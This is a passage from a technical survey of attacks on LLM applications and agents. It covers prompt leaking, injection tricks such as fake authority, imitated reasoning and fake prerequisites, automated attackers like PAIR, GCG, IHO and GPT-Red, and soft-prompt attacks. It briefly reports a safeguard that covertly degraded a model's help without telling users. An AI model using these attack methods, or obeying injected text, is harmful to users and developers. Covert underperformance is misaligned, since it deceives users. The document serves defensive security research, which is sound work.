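Applications built on open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama series, are the most exposed. Anyone can download the model and compute gradients, although an attacker still has to find out which model the application uses. The download doesn't include the application's system prompt or its detectors. Some detectors are public too, including Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma. McKenzie and colleagues advise developers not to release their own detectors, or closely related ones, because attackers can practice on them.

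Access to token probabilities varies among closed models. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user wrote that no OpenAI reasoning model had offered them since o1-preview. In another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user reported that, with reasoning turned off, a request for the 20 most probable tokens worked on GPT-5.4 but not on GPT-5.4 mini. These are users' reports rather than official documentation. Where the probabilities are available, they go to the developer who calls the model, and an ordinary chat window doesn't display them.

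Fine-tuning interfaces, which let customers train a provider's model further on their own examples, may also report the training loss. Since the loss depends on the probabilities the model gives to the customer's text, it can provide a form of score access even if the chat interface returns only text. Customers can also use fine-tuning to weaken a model's safety training. Hong and colleagues class this as a white-box attack, though a customer may be able to do it without seeing the weights. The attack affects only the customer's own version of the model, so it would not weaken the one behind Dana's assistant.

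Developers normally see every tool call, because their own code has to run it. In Anthropic's API, a call to one of the developer's tools arrives as a separate block in the reply. Some applications also show these calls to users. An attacker who tests injections from their own account on such an application can see, for example, that the assistant looked up the right address but never called the mail tool, and can then concentrate on the missing step.

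It is often easy for an attacker to tell which component refused a query. McKenzie and colleagues reported in 2025 that the API for Claude Opus 4 disclosed which component had blocked a query, and that an attacker could infer the same for GPT-5 by comparing successive queries. Anthropic's current documentation still distinguishes the types of refusal. *Handle streaming refusals* lists three: a block by a detector carries the stop reason "refusal", a failed input check returns an error code, and the model's own refusal is ordinary text. *Refusals and fallback* adds that a detector's refusal usually names the policy area, such as "cyber" or "bio". An attacker with an API account therefore has semi-separable access.

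Honest customers benefit from the same information. A developer can send a refused request to another model, and a user can find out why an answer has changed. In June 2026 Anthropic introduced a safeguard that made Claude Fable 5 less effective at certain work on frontier language models without telling the user. After an outcry, the company apologised, made the safeguard visible, and planned to give API users a reason for each flagged request (Willison, 2026).

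Anthropic also charges for some requests that a detector refuses before the model produces any output, including those in the biology category. It says it does this to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. It doesn't charge for such refusals in the cyber category, where false alarms are more common, but they still count towards the customer's rate limit. These rules don't change the attacker's access, but they use up the attacker's budget faster.

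Another of the charged categories covers requests for the model's internal reasoning. Anthropic's help pages describe attempts to extract that reasoning as a way to copy the model's abilities, but blocking them also withholds the signal that most reduced the number of queries Kaneko and Baldwin's attackers needed.

Outsiders see much less of this. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that the detectors for its Fable models check files, search results and content from connected services as well as the user's messages. When a detector blocks a request in the Claude app, the user sees a notice and usually gets an answer from another model. If an email from the printing firm triggered the block, the firm would not see the notice shown to Dana.

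### Leaked system prompts

Attackers can also learn about a system by querying it, and the system prompt is an obvious target. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, tested 1,200 applications, 200 from each of six commercial platforms that included OpenAI's GPT Store and ByteDance's Coze. They sent known prompt-leaking queries from public sources, repeating each one ten times. Overall, 1,064 applications leaked their prompts, and the rate on each platform was between 81% and 93.5%.

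The developer confirmed the leak in some cases. In the others, at least seven of the ten replies had to agree in content, and two researchers had to accept the result after separate reviews. Agreement, which *Just Ask* also relies on, is good evidence but not proof, because a model might produce the same plausible but false instructions several times. The sample came from platforms where people build and share applications, so the rates may not hold for a company's internal assistant.

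About 52% of the applications that leaked their prompts had instructions in them meant to prevent it, so such instructions often fail. They may still prevent some leaks, but the researchers couldn't measure this because they couldn't read the prompts that stayed hidden.

All of the leaked prompts revealed the application's main task and operating rules. Yang and colleagues found details of tools and workflows in 5.1% of cases and credentials or other access secrets in 1.6%. One travel planner's prompt contained the key to a mapping service. Anyone who read the prompt could have used the key at the developer's expense. In 0.8% of cases, the prompt included the application's rules for resisting jailbreaks and injections. An attacker who has those rules can write text that avoids the conditions for refusal.

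A leaked prompt can reduce the number of queries the attacker needs, though it doesn't change what each query returns. In the example with four choices, a prompt that revealed the right format would leave three choices to guess, and the average number of attempts without partial feedback would fall from 160,000 to 8,000. The attacker could also put the leaked prompt into a similar model and practise on the copy, with full feedback and no risk of a ban. The copy would lack any separate detector and Dana's own files, so an attack that worked on it might still fail on the real assistant.

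Testers should therefore extend Kerckhoffs's principle to the system prompt and assume that the attacker has read it. Developers who assume the same will keep credentials out of the prompt.

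## Attacks written in ordinary text

An attacker with text-only access can't compute gradients, but they can write persuasive text, see what the application does, and revise it. People first did this by hand, and researchers now often use a second language model to do it. The manipulations have changed less than the methods of finding wording that works on a particular target.

### What the manipulations exploit

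Developers train models to give some sources more weight than others, and an attacker can exploit this with false authority, by making a passage look as if it came from someone the model should obey. The printing firm's email to Dana might include a line that appears to come from her IT department and asks for a blank test message. When Nasr and colleagues attacked models that had been trained to resist injections, their attacking model mostly succeeded by imitating system prompts.

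A newer variant imitates the model's own reasoning. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI preprint, describes a planted search result written in the style of the target's private notes. The result cited a made-up policy, which the target then treated as its own earlier conclusion. Ye and colleagues' work on role confusion explains that this can succeed because the model recognises its own reasoning largely by style.

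An attacker can also exploit the model's effort to finish the user's task by presenting the malicious step as a prerequisite. The printing firm could write that its invoices open only after the recipient's assistant has sent a blank test message. Reminding the model of Dana's request doesn't help much, because the extra step seems to serve that request. Nasr and colleagues used this trick against a defence that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Such notes often contain no obvious attempt to override instructions, so a detector that flagged them would also flag many legitimate office notices.

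Role-play, mainly a jailbreak technique, exploits the freedom that models allow in fiction. Suppose the developer has banned Dana's assistant from writing poems. She could ask for a scene from a play in which a character recites a poem.

An attacker who redefines the task leaves the user's request in place but changes what its words mean. The printing firm's email might say that, under its new numbering, "the March invoice" is the one it issued in February. The assistant would then send the wrong file to accounts while appearing to do what Dana asked. In one of Nasr and colleagues' tests, a model had to label the sentiment of a text, and the injected passage changed the task to detecting spam, with sentiment as one of the clues. They note that such changes can be very hard to detect.

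In gradual escalation, an attacker builds on the conversation so far, making each request go only a little further than the last one the model granted. Dana might ask for a rhyming subject line, then a rhyming couplet, then four verses. Wallace and colleagues built training tasks in which an attacker steers a harmless conversation over several turns before making the forbidden request. They say their attacking model has had less training on attacks this long. Escalation suits a user better than an outsider like the printing firm, which sends one email and gets no reply.

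Attackers often combine these tricks. An email could claim to come from the IT department and also say that the test message must go out first. Nasr and colleagues' search program tried such disguises along with encodings, misspellings, other languages, and formats ranging from computer code to poems. The researchers noticed no completely new strategy in the results. The program was useful for finding which known trick, in which wording, got past a given defence.

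### Models that rewrite their own attacks

PAIR and TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), both from 2023, established the basic design. An attacking model writes a prompt, the target answers, and a judge model scores the answer. The attacking model then uses the answer and score to write a new version. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) describes PAIR as a conversation over many rounds and TAP as a tree search. TAP writes several variants of each draft and drops those with low scores. In the tests in *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), TAP wrote three variants of each surviving draft, kept at most eight drafts at a time, and had 250 attempts at each task.

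PAIR looks weak today partly because researchers often run it with a small budget. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, which introduced IHO, reports that PAIR's standard configuration succeeded on 19% of behaviours against Llama-3-8B, compared with 33% when PAIR was given 512 target generations per behaviour. Against the Circuit Breakers version of the same model, the larger budget raised PAIR's success rate only from 0% to 5%.

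Nasr and colleagues' evolutionary search has the same basic parts but keeps a much larger memory of past attempts. In each round, a *mutator* model receives the attacker's goal and a sample of earlier attempts, some among the best so far and others chosen at random. Each comes with its score and a description of what the target did. The mutator (Gemini 2.5 Pro in these tests) proposes eight new candidates. The program runs each on the defended agent, and a critic model scores the outcome from 1 to 10.

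The program then sorts the candidates into a grid by length and by how much they differ from one another, and keeps only the best candidate in each cell. If it kept only the top scorers, the pool would soon fill with near-copies of one attack. In an attack on Dana's assistant, the program could therefore keep a short, friendly note that scored 5 as well as a long, official procedure that scored 7. If no variant of the procedure scored above 7, the mutator could still work from the note.

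The search could make up to 800 queries per scenario, in 100 rounds of eight, but it usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. Nasr and colleagues suspect that several searches in parallel would find more than a single long search would. They also tried a simpler version with a single pool, which did worse in a few settings, but they concluded that the exact algorithm matters little. The attacker's access varied between tests. Against detectors, the search also received the detector's confidence score, so those results assume an attacker who can see that score.

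### Training the attacker

The mutator's weights never change, so it starts every new scenario with the same tendencies. Reinforcement learning updates the attacking model's weights to make outputs that earned high scores more likely.

Nasr and colleagues' attacking model works in sessions of five tries. It sends a candidate attack to the defended system, receives the response and a score, and uses both to write the next one. The best of the five scores is the session's result. The researchers ran 32 independent sessions (160 tries) for each sample, then updated the model's weights with the Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) algorithm.

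GRPO judges each session against the others in its group. If a session earns reward r, and the group's rewards have mean μ and standard deviation σ, its advantage is

A = (r − μ) / σ

Suppose four sessions receive rewards of 2, 2, 2 and 6. The mean is 3 and the standard deviation is about 1.7, so the advantage is about −0.6 for each weak session and +1.7 for the strong one. The update makes the text from the strong session more likely and the text from the others less likely. If all four rewards had been 2, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from these sessions.

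This is a serious problem when the reward is only success or failure and the target is strong. RL-Hammer, a GRPO-trained attacker, deals with it by training on a weak and a strong target together. PISmith, a similar attacker, gives extra weight to its rare successes. According to *Climbing the Hill*, both fail against frontier models because they never find a first success to learn from.

Nasr and colleagues used graded scores instead. For several defences, the score depended on the probability the target model assigned to the desired output, so an attacker would need access to those probabilities to copy the method. Their attacking model did badly at first against a defence called Data Sentinel. Midway through training, it found a few attacks that partly worked and quickly refined them into a reliable one. Against other defences, its score rose more smoothly.

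IHO also trains the attacker, but it uses a different learning rule and a masked diffusion model, which starts from a row of blanks and fills them in gradually, in any order, instead of writing from left to right. The model receives the forbidden behaviour as context and fills in a prompt of 32 tokens. Limbach and colleagues chose this design partly because, unlike PAIR and TAP, it doesn't need hand-written instructions about which strategies to use.

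Let B be the set of behaviours and A_θ the attacking model with weights θ. For each behaviour b, the attacker produces a prompt p, the target M produces a reply y, and a judge gives a harmfulness score h(b, y) between 0 and 1. IHO looks for the weights that maximise the average expected score:

max over θ of (1/|B|) Σ E[h(b, y)], with p drawn from A_θ(· | b) and y from M(· | p)

The sum runs over all the behaviours in B. Reinforcement learning can pursue this goal without gradients from the target, but it needs new replies from the target at every training step. To save queries, IHO learns from pairs of prompts whose replies the judge has already scored, and it can use each pair several times. In each pair, p⁺ drew a high-scoring reply and p⁻ a low-scoring one. Write π_θ for the probability that the attacker being trained gives to a prompt, and π₀ for the probability it had before training.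 The loss for one pair, which comes from a method called Direct Preference Optimization, is

L = −log σ( β [ log(π_θ(p⁺)/π₀(p⁺)) − log(π_θ(p⁻)/π₀(p⁻)) ] )

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the attacker can move from its starting point. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the good prompt and halves that of the bad one, the loss falls to about 0.22 with β set to 1. The formula doesn't include the target, so the target can be a remote service protected by detectors. Limbach and colleagues repeat the process for several cycles, each time using the improved attacker to write the prompts for the next set of pairs.

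The table gives the share of behaviours on which each attack succeeded at least once, with 512 target generations per behaviour. Jailbreak-R1 is an attacker fine-tuned with reinforcement learning, and the untrained diffusion model is IHO's starting point. The first four result columns cover the 60 behaviours used to train IHO, and the last covers 40 other behaviours against the same targets.

| Target | PAIR | Untrained diffusion model | Jailbreak-R1 | IHO | IHO, new behaviours |
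|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 57% | 85% | 88% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83% | 68% | 92% | 87% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with detector | 22% | 33% | 38% | 55% | 65% |
| Llama-3-8B | 33% | 58% | 72% | 73% | 80% |
| Llama-3-8B with Circuit Breakers | 5% | 32% | 13% | 62% | 72% |
| The same with detector | 7% | 13% | 7% | 35% | 57% |
| Llama-3-8B with latent adversarial training | 5% | 17% | 22% | 55% | 45% |
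| Llama-3-8B with continuous adversarial training | 15% | 12% | 42% | 57% | 53% |

IHO outperforms Jailbreak-R1 when there is a defence to adapt to, but has little or no lead on undefended models. IHO often did better on the new behaviours than on those it had trained on. Limbach and colleagues think the new ones were slightly easier, since other attacks also did better on them. The 512 generations for the new behaviours exclude the queries IHO had already used to train against the same target. These figures also come from an automated judge, so they are probably too high.

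### GPT-Red

OpenAI has trained its own attackers on a much larger scale. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company used automated attacks based on reinforcement learning to find weaknesses in its browser agent. In July 2026, OpenAI announced a stronger attacking model, GPT-Red. To build it, Wallace and colleagues started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computation as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning of its production models.

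GPT-Red learned by self-play, in which it and several defending models train against each other. A training round begins with a task for the defender, a goal for GPT-Red, and one place where GPT-Red may insert text, such as the body of an email. GPT-Red drafts an attack in a file, tries it on the defender, and edits the file based on the result. It submits a final version when it stops revising or runs out of time. Software rejects that version if it breaks the rules, for instance by changing something that a real outsider couldn't reach. Otherwise, the defender attempts its task with the attack in place. GPT-Red receives a reward if the attack succeeds, and the defender receives one for resisting it and completing the task.

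As the defenders improved, old attacks stopped earning rewards and GPT-Red had to find new ones. It sometimes received token probabilities as well as the defender's actions, so it often had more than text-only access during training.

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the post that accompanied the preprint, reports that GPT-Red found a working attack against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios from a public prompt injection contest, compared with 13% for human attackers. GPT-Red had not trained on any of these scenarios. Practice against the target explains part of its lead. In the preprint, an ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it couldn't query the target, and much better when it could.

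Wallace and colleagues also tested GPT-Red on a vending machine in OpenAI's office. An agent built by Andon Labs ran the machine, talking to customers on Slack, setting prices and ordering stock. GPT-Red received a description of the system and practised on a simulation, then attacked the live agent and achieved all three of its goals. It cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, got the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order. GPT-Red did this by inventing metadata that made a message appear to come from an administrator.

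A further test used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running on GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 each made three runs at ten tasks that involved leaking data. They made similar progress on the easier tasks, but then GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and success rates fell sharply. In the contest scenarios, GPT-Red's average success rate against GPT-5.6 was below 4%. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. Attacks that imitate the model's reasoning had succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1, but succeeded less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

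The later figures are averages over attempts, so they aren't directly comparable with the 84%, which is the share of scenarios where at least one attack worked. If every attempt had an independent 4% chance, an attacker with 25 attempts would succeed in about 64% of scenarios. The true figure may well be lower, because real attempts aren't independent and some scenarios may have no working attack.

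OpenAI trained GPT-Red, trained the defender on its attacks, and measured the results. A model trained against GPT-Red may do worse against an attacker that uses different methods. Wallace and colleagues partly tested for this by holding back the strongest attacks and whole categories of task from training. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these sets, although grading errors account for some of the failures. OpenAI hasn't released GPT-Red or the details of its training, so outsiders can't repeat the tests.

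### People against programs

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Each challenge paired a user's task from AgentDojo with an attacker's goal, and participants wrote the text that would reach the agent. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it ran, far more than the printing firm would see. But they didn't know which model they were attacking or that a defence might be in place.

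The researchers could compare the participants with the evolutionary search in 29 scenarios. At least one participant succeeded in each scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the humans, because up to several hundred people attempted each scenario and the search had a single run. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

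Most submissions failed. In one challenge with an undefended GPT-5 Mini, only about 0.2% worked. The contest was effective because many people with varied approaches took part, and a single good idea was enough to break a scenario.

Humans won that contest, and less than a year later GPT-Red beat them by 84% to 13%. GPT-Red is a much stronger attacker than the 2025 search program, but the two human figures, 100% and 13%, also measure different things. The 100% is based on the whole crowd's best attempt. Wallace and colleagues describe the 13% as an average, which would also count the failures of weaker attackers. The scenarios and target models were different too. Wallace and colleagues warn that GPT-Red isn't better than people in every respect, since people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it never produces.

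### One trick in thousands of wordings

An attacker that succeeds thousands of times may have found only a few weaknesses. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* noted that automated attackers often repeat known strategies or produce new ones that don't work. A related paper, *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), tried to make successful attacks more varied. Newer methods still have this problem, which matters most to developers who train models on the attacks they find.

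He and colleagues tested this with RL-Hammer and PISmith. They ran both attackers on 560 tasks, collected every injection that worked, and used each attacker's collection to harden the models it had broken. PISmith looked like the better attacker. With Qwen3-4B as the target, it broke 69% of the tasks, compared with 33% for RL-Hammer, and collected 7,132 successful injections to RL-Hammer's 4,282. With Llama-3.1-8B, it was slightly ahead, at 27% to 25%.

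The researchers hardened each model in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by training it to copy correct behaviour. They then attacked the hardened models with three methods not used in training and recorded the highest of the three success rates.

| Model and training method | Hardened on RL-Hammer's attacks | Hardened on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% |
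| Qwen3-4B, copying | 15.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, copying | 15.0% | 20.0% |

Training on PISmith's attacks produced the weaker model in three of the four setups. But the test had only 40 tasks, so each task is worth 2.5 percentage points. Three of the four differences are only one or two tasks, and the 20-point gap for Qwen3-4B is the only large one. The results show that attacks that break more tasks aren't always better training material, but they are weak evidence that PISmith's attacks are generally worse for training.

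He et al. think the attackers undergo *mode collapse*, settling on a few strategies and reusing them. When training rewards each success, it gives the attacker no incentive to find a second trick once the first one works. Both methods encourage some variation, but in wording. RL-Hammer's developers reported that their attacker achieved this variation by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text. PISmith encourages variation less once the attacker succeeds often enough.

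To measure how varied the strategies were, the researchers had a language model describe how each successful injection diverted the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. They condensed these descriptions into a short list of strategies. Another model then graded how well the list explained attacks from a different source, and the researchers rescaled the grades to run from 0 to 1. If an attacker kept discovering new strategies, this score should have risen during training. For RL-Hammer, it levelled off at about 0.20 with Qwen3-4B and 0.35 with Llama-3.1-8B. PISmith's score stayed flat or fell after the early stages.

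The attacker in PIPETTE, a system built by He and colleagues, earns an extra reward for a successful attack that the current list explains poorly. The extra reward is 1 minus the list's score on that attack, so a score of 0.2 adds 0.8. The attacker eventually reached scores of about 0.60 and 0.77 on the same two models. On AgentDojo, the team reports attack success rates between 0% and 10% against PIPETTE's hardened models under adaptive search. This result needs independent confirmation because the team was comparing its own method with rivals and language models did the describing and grading.

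OpenAI ran into the same problem while developing GPT-Red. When Wallace and colleagues trained it against a single defender, it often settled on one narrow kind of attack. They added more defenders, each resistant to different attacks, so that no single kind of attack would work on all of them. In one run with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on others, which suggests that GPT-Red had learned to look for weaknesses specific to each defender.

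Counts of successful human attacks need the same caution. Participants in Nasr and colleagues' contest produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, a defence that uses special markers to set trusted text apart. But the contest also paid $200 for the shortest working text in each challenge, which encouraged people to trim attacks that already worked, so many of the 265 may be shorter versions of the same few ideas.

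## Soft prompts and gradient-guided attacks

A model converts each input token into a vector, called an embedding, before processing it. An attacker who has the model's weights can skip the tokens and optimise a sequence of these vectors directly. The optimised sequence is called a soft prompt.

Developers have long used soft prompts to adapt a model to a task with little compute and without changing its weights. Yang, Zeng and colleagues, who measured how often applications leak their system prompts, use a soft prompt as a defence that keeps the model's attention on the instruction not to leak. An attacker trains a soft prompt in much the same way, but with a different goal.

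### How an attacker computes a soft prompt

A soft prompt s has L vectors of d numbers each, where d is the length of the model's embeddings. Suppose the developer of Dana's assistant has banned poems, and an attacker with the weights wants one anyway. The attacker takes the embeddings of the request x, appends s, and chooses the start of a compliant reply as the target t, such as "Sure, here is a poem about invoices". The loss is the negative log-probability of that reply, given the request and the vectors:

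loss(s) = −log f(t | x, s)

The attacker begins with arbitrary vectors and repeats this update:

s ← s − α · sign(∇loss(s))

Here ∇loss(s) contains the gradient for each number in s, the sign function reduces each entry to +1 or −1, and α is the step size. If α is 0.001, a number with a gradient of 0.4 falls by 0.001, and a number with a gradient of −0.02 rises by 0.001. This form of the update comes from *Soft Prompt Threats* by Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), who found it more stable than the four alternatives they tried.

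Llama-2-7B, a common test model, has embeddings of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. With a soft prompt of 20 vectors, the attacker controls 81,920 numbers, and a single gradient calculation gives a direction for changing all of them. A small change to the soft prompt usually makes a small change to the loss, so the attacker can reduce the loss steadily. With 20 tokens, there are 32,000²⁰ possible strings, or about 10⁹⁰. The possible soft prompts are even more numerous, but text is harder to search because tokens are discrete and can't be adjusted by small amounts.

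### Schwinn and colleagues' experiments

The researchers attacked Llama-2, Vicuna, Mistral and the detector Llama Guard, all with about seven billion parameters. They ran *individual* attacks, optimising a separate soft prompt for each harmful request, and *universal* attacks, optimising one soft prompt for many requests by minimising the average loss.

Individual attacks succeeded on every request with every model, except on Vicuna with a single-vector soft prompt, where they succeeded on 99.4%. A request counted as broken if the model complied at any point during the optimisation. Judging only the reply at the first step where the target opening appeared gave a success rate as low as 68.5% on Llama-2. The judge only searched for refusal phrases, so a nonsensical reply could count as a success.

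An individual soft prompt attack took nine steps on average to produce the target opening, which Schwinn and colleagues put at four orders of magnitude faster than comparable text attacks. They also compared universal soft prompts with fine-tuning, which removes a model's safety training by changing its weights. Fine-tuning Llama-2 for 50 steps gave a success rate of 88.8%. A universal soft prompt, optimised on 130 requests and tested on the rest, reached the same rate after 30 steps and 93.6% after 90, and needed less memory.

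Soft prompts can also recover information that a model has supposedly forgotten. One test used a version of Llama-2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. On 55 questions about the books, the original model answered 34.5% correctly and the altered one 3.6%. The best soft prompts raised the altered model's score to 30.9%, although the target reply used to optimize them never contained the answer.

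Much of that recovery may have come from repeated attempts. The 30.9% includes every question for which any of several replies contained the right answer, while the original model had one try at each. Drawing 100 random replies to each question without a soft prompt recovered 27.8%. The two methods together reached 38.2%, above the original model's score. The experiment is good evidence that the model still held the information, but weaker evidence that finding it required control of the embeddings.

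### What newer tests have changed

Stricter judging has lowered some of the success rates. In *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) tested Schwinn and colleagues' attack, a version of the token-swapping attack GCG, and their own method, Prompt Embedding Optimization (PEO), on 520 harmful requests. PEO slightly alters the embeddings of the words already in the request instead of appending new vectors. They scored the replies to each attack once by searching for refusal phrases and once with two language models, counting a reply as harmful only if both models classified it that way.

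| Model | Appended soft prompt: phrase search | Two judges | GCG: phrase search | Two judges | PEO: phrase search | Two judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 70% | 46% | 81% | 29% | 71% | 79% |
| Llama-2-7B | 41% | 49% | 55% | 38% | 60% | 72% |
| Qwen3-4B | 19% | 18% | 15% | 8% | 39% | 73% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83% | 18% | 48% | 23% | 88% | 76% |

The phrase search makes errors in both directions. On Llama-3.2, it gave the appended soft prompt a success rate of 83%, while the judges accepted only 18%. Some of PEO's failures show how the search can overcount successes. In these, the model began as if to comply, then produced only a list of chapter headings. In other cases, the search missed a harmful reply because it contained a phrase from the refusal list.

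PEO did best on every model, but that may be partly because it retries, not only because of where it applies its changes. It attacks a request up to four times. The first attempt uses the plain target reply, and each later one adds a different structure to it, such as a numbered list. Measured by the phrase search, the retries raised PEO's success rate on Llama-2 from 22% to 60%.

An attacker with access to the embeddings may not need gradients. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations* (Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues, 2026) ran each model repeatedly on the same request, adding fresh random noise to the request's embeddings each time. With enough repeats, each of the 100 JailbreakBench requests drew at least one harmful reply from all six open models tested. Appended soft prompts averaged an 81% success rate, and an improved version of GCG averaged 75.2%.

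Two of the six models complied with nearly everything without any attack, which inflates those averages. Llama-3.1-8B, the safest, complied with 8% of requests without an attack and 58% with soft prompts. Dubey and colleagues also ran their own attack more times on the harder requests, but ran each competing attack 20 times. They report that extra runs didn't help the competing attacks. They read every reply that their automated judge labelled unsafe, so false alarms by the judge are unlikely to explain the result.

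*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), which proposes a defence, reports that attackers who control the whole embedding "essentially always succeed against all methods" unless the tester restricts them. The successful vectors had almost the same length and direction as the originals, so limiting the size of the change didn't help. The tests instead limited which numbers in each embedding the attacker could change. For Gemma 2 9B, one setting allowed changes to 112 of the 3,584 numbers.

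Success rates for appended soft prompts in these studies range from 17%, in Li and colleagues' test of Llama-3.2 on HarmBench requests, to 100%. The studies used different models, optimisation methods, numbers of attempts and judges, so their rates are not good evidence of a trend over time.

### The gap between a soft prompt and real text

An attacker has to convert a soft prompt to text before typing it into a chat window. The obvious way is to replace each vector with the token whose embedding is nearest. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with "invoice" at (1, 2) and "receipt" at (2, 1). If the optimiser moves "invoice" to (1.1, 1.9), the nearest token is still "invoice", so the conversion undoes the attack.

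Converting PEO's vectors back to the nearest tokens returned the original request, word for word, on all four models. Li and colleagues present this as an advantage because the prompt looks unchanged, but typing that text into an application would send an ordinary request with no attack in it.

Researchers call this loss of effect the *discretisation gap*. It also affects an appended soft prompt that starts from arbitrary vectors. Such a prompt does convert to new text, but nothing in the optimisation ensures that the text works. Limbach and colleagues cite the gap as a reason to train an attacking model, which outputs tokens directly, rather than optimise vectors and convert them.

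*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced GCG, measured how often different methods could make Vicuna-7B output an exact target string. PEZ and GBDA, two earlier methods that optimise in a continuous space before settling on tokens, never produced an exact match. GCG, which considers only real tokens, produced one in 88 of 100 cases.

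Attacks can also use a model's internals while keeping the prompt in ordinary language. *LatentBreak* (2025) describes an attack that replaces words in a request with close equivalents, keeping replacements that move the model's internal representation of the request towards those of harmless requests. Every candidate is readable text, so no conversion is necessary.

### How GCG chooses token swaps

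GCG appends a suffix of about 20 tokens to a request and changes the suffix one token at a time to minimize the same loss used for a soft prompt. Zou and colleagues chose a target in which the model's response opens by agreeing to help and repeating the request, because targeting "Sure" alone could produce a suffix that makes the model drop the request and do something else.

The gradient enters through a different way of writing tokens. GCG represents each token as a row with one entry for every token in the vocabulary, containing a 1 at the token's own place and 0 everywhere else. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to that row. Replacing token a with token b changes the loss by approximately

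g_b − g_a

so one gradient calculation gives an estimate for every possible swap at every position. GCG then repeats four steps:

1. For each position, shortlist the tokens with the most negative gradients.
2. Make 512 copies of the string, and in each copy replace the token at a random position with a random one from that position's shortlist.
3. Run the model on every copy to find its actual loss.
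4. Keep the copy with the lowest loss.

GCG can't skip the third step, running the model to measure the loss, because the gradient is only accurate for small changes and a swap is a large one. Suppose the loss is 2.0, and the estimated loss is 1.2 after one swap and 1.5 after another. When GCG runs the model, the actual losses are 2.3 and 1.7, so it keeps the second swap.

Without the gradient, the attacker would have to guess which token changes to test or try them all. A string of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 has 639,980 possible one-token changes. GCG tests 512 candidates per step, or 0.08% of that number. A full run of 500 steps tests 256,000, which is still fewer than the number of one-token changes to a single string.

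AutoPrompt, an older method, works almost identically to GCG, but it picks one position before each step and tests swaps only there. With the same number of trials, it produced the exact string in 25% of cases, compared with 88% for GCG.

GCG can also search for a universal string by adding up the losses for several requests. It starts with one request and adds another each time the string works on all the current ones. Zou and colleagues also added up the losses across several models, hoping to find strings that would work on models they couldn't inspect.

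### Why gradient attacks on text remain unreliable

Simple gradient methods broke image defences more effectively than any person could. Nasr and colleagues say researchers expected the same success with language models, but the text versions were slow, expensive and dependent on careful tuning. They think the main difficulty is that small changes in wording can shift a model's behaviour in large and unpredictable ways. They recommend attacks that work directly with text.

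They don't claim that gradient attacks always fail. Their own gradient attack succeeded on 96% of harmful behaviours against RPO, a defence that adds an optimised prompt, compared with 98% for reinforcement learning. But when a gradient attack fails, it is hard to tell whether the defence is strong or the search is weak. GCG's failure against Circuit Breakers, for example, came from a weak search, since Limbach and colleagues' own attack often succeeded against the same defence.

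Another problem with GCG is that its loss rewards only the opening words of a response. A model can start with "Sure, here is" and then refuse or ramble. This helps explain why, in Li and colleagues' test, GCG's success rate on Vicuna was 81% when measured by phrase search but 29% when scored by two judges.

GCG's long running time also discourages thorough testing. On one A100 graphics processor, the improved version that Dubey and colleagues tested took an average of 7 minutes per request on Qwen2.5-1.5B and 29 minutes on Llama-3.1-8B. At that rate, 100 requests on the Llama model would take about two days. A tester who gives up early will probably underestimate how vulnerable the model is.

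### When a soft prompt can reach an application

Most applications accept only text, so an attacker can't send them soft prompts. If Dana's company runs its assistant on an open-weight model, an attacker can download that model and optimise a soft prompt on the copy, but neither Dana nor the printing firm can put vectors into an email. The attacker would have to send text instead, such as a GCG string found with the copy's gradients. Someone who wants harmful output for their own use doesn't need the application, because they can run the copy with the soft prompt themselves.

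Some servers accept embeddings, the vectors that represent text inside a model, in place of the text itself. vLLM, a popular open-source program for running models, accepts them if the operator has turned on a special option, according to its documentation page *Prompt Embedding Inputs*. In the chat interface, users can put embeddings in any message, including the system message. An older version of the page covers only the simpler completions interface, so vLLM now accepts embeddings in more places than it used to.

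NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings* describes a similar feature for the company's server software. Operators have ordinary reasons to want it, such as converting confidential prompts to vectors before sending them, or storing the vectors of prompts they use often. A proxy between the client and the model checks each request and converts text into vectors. The proxy can also receive vectors from the client, so an attacker whose vectors pass its checks would have the capability Schwinn and colleagues assumed.

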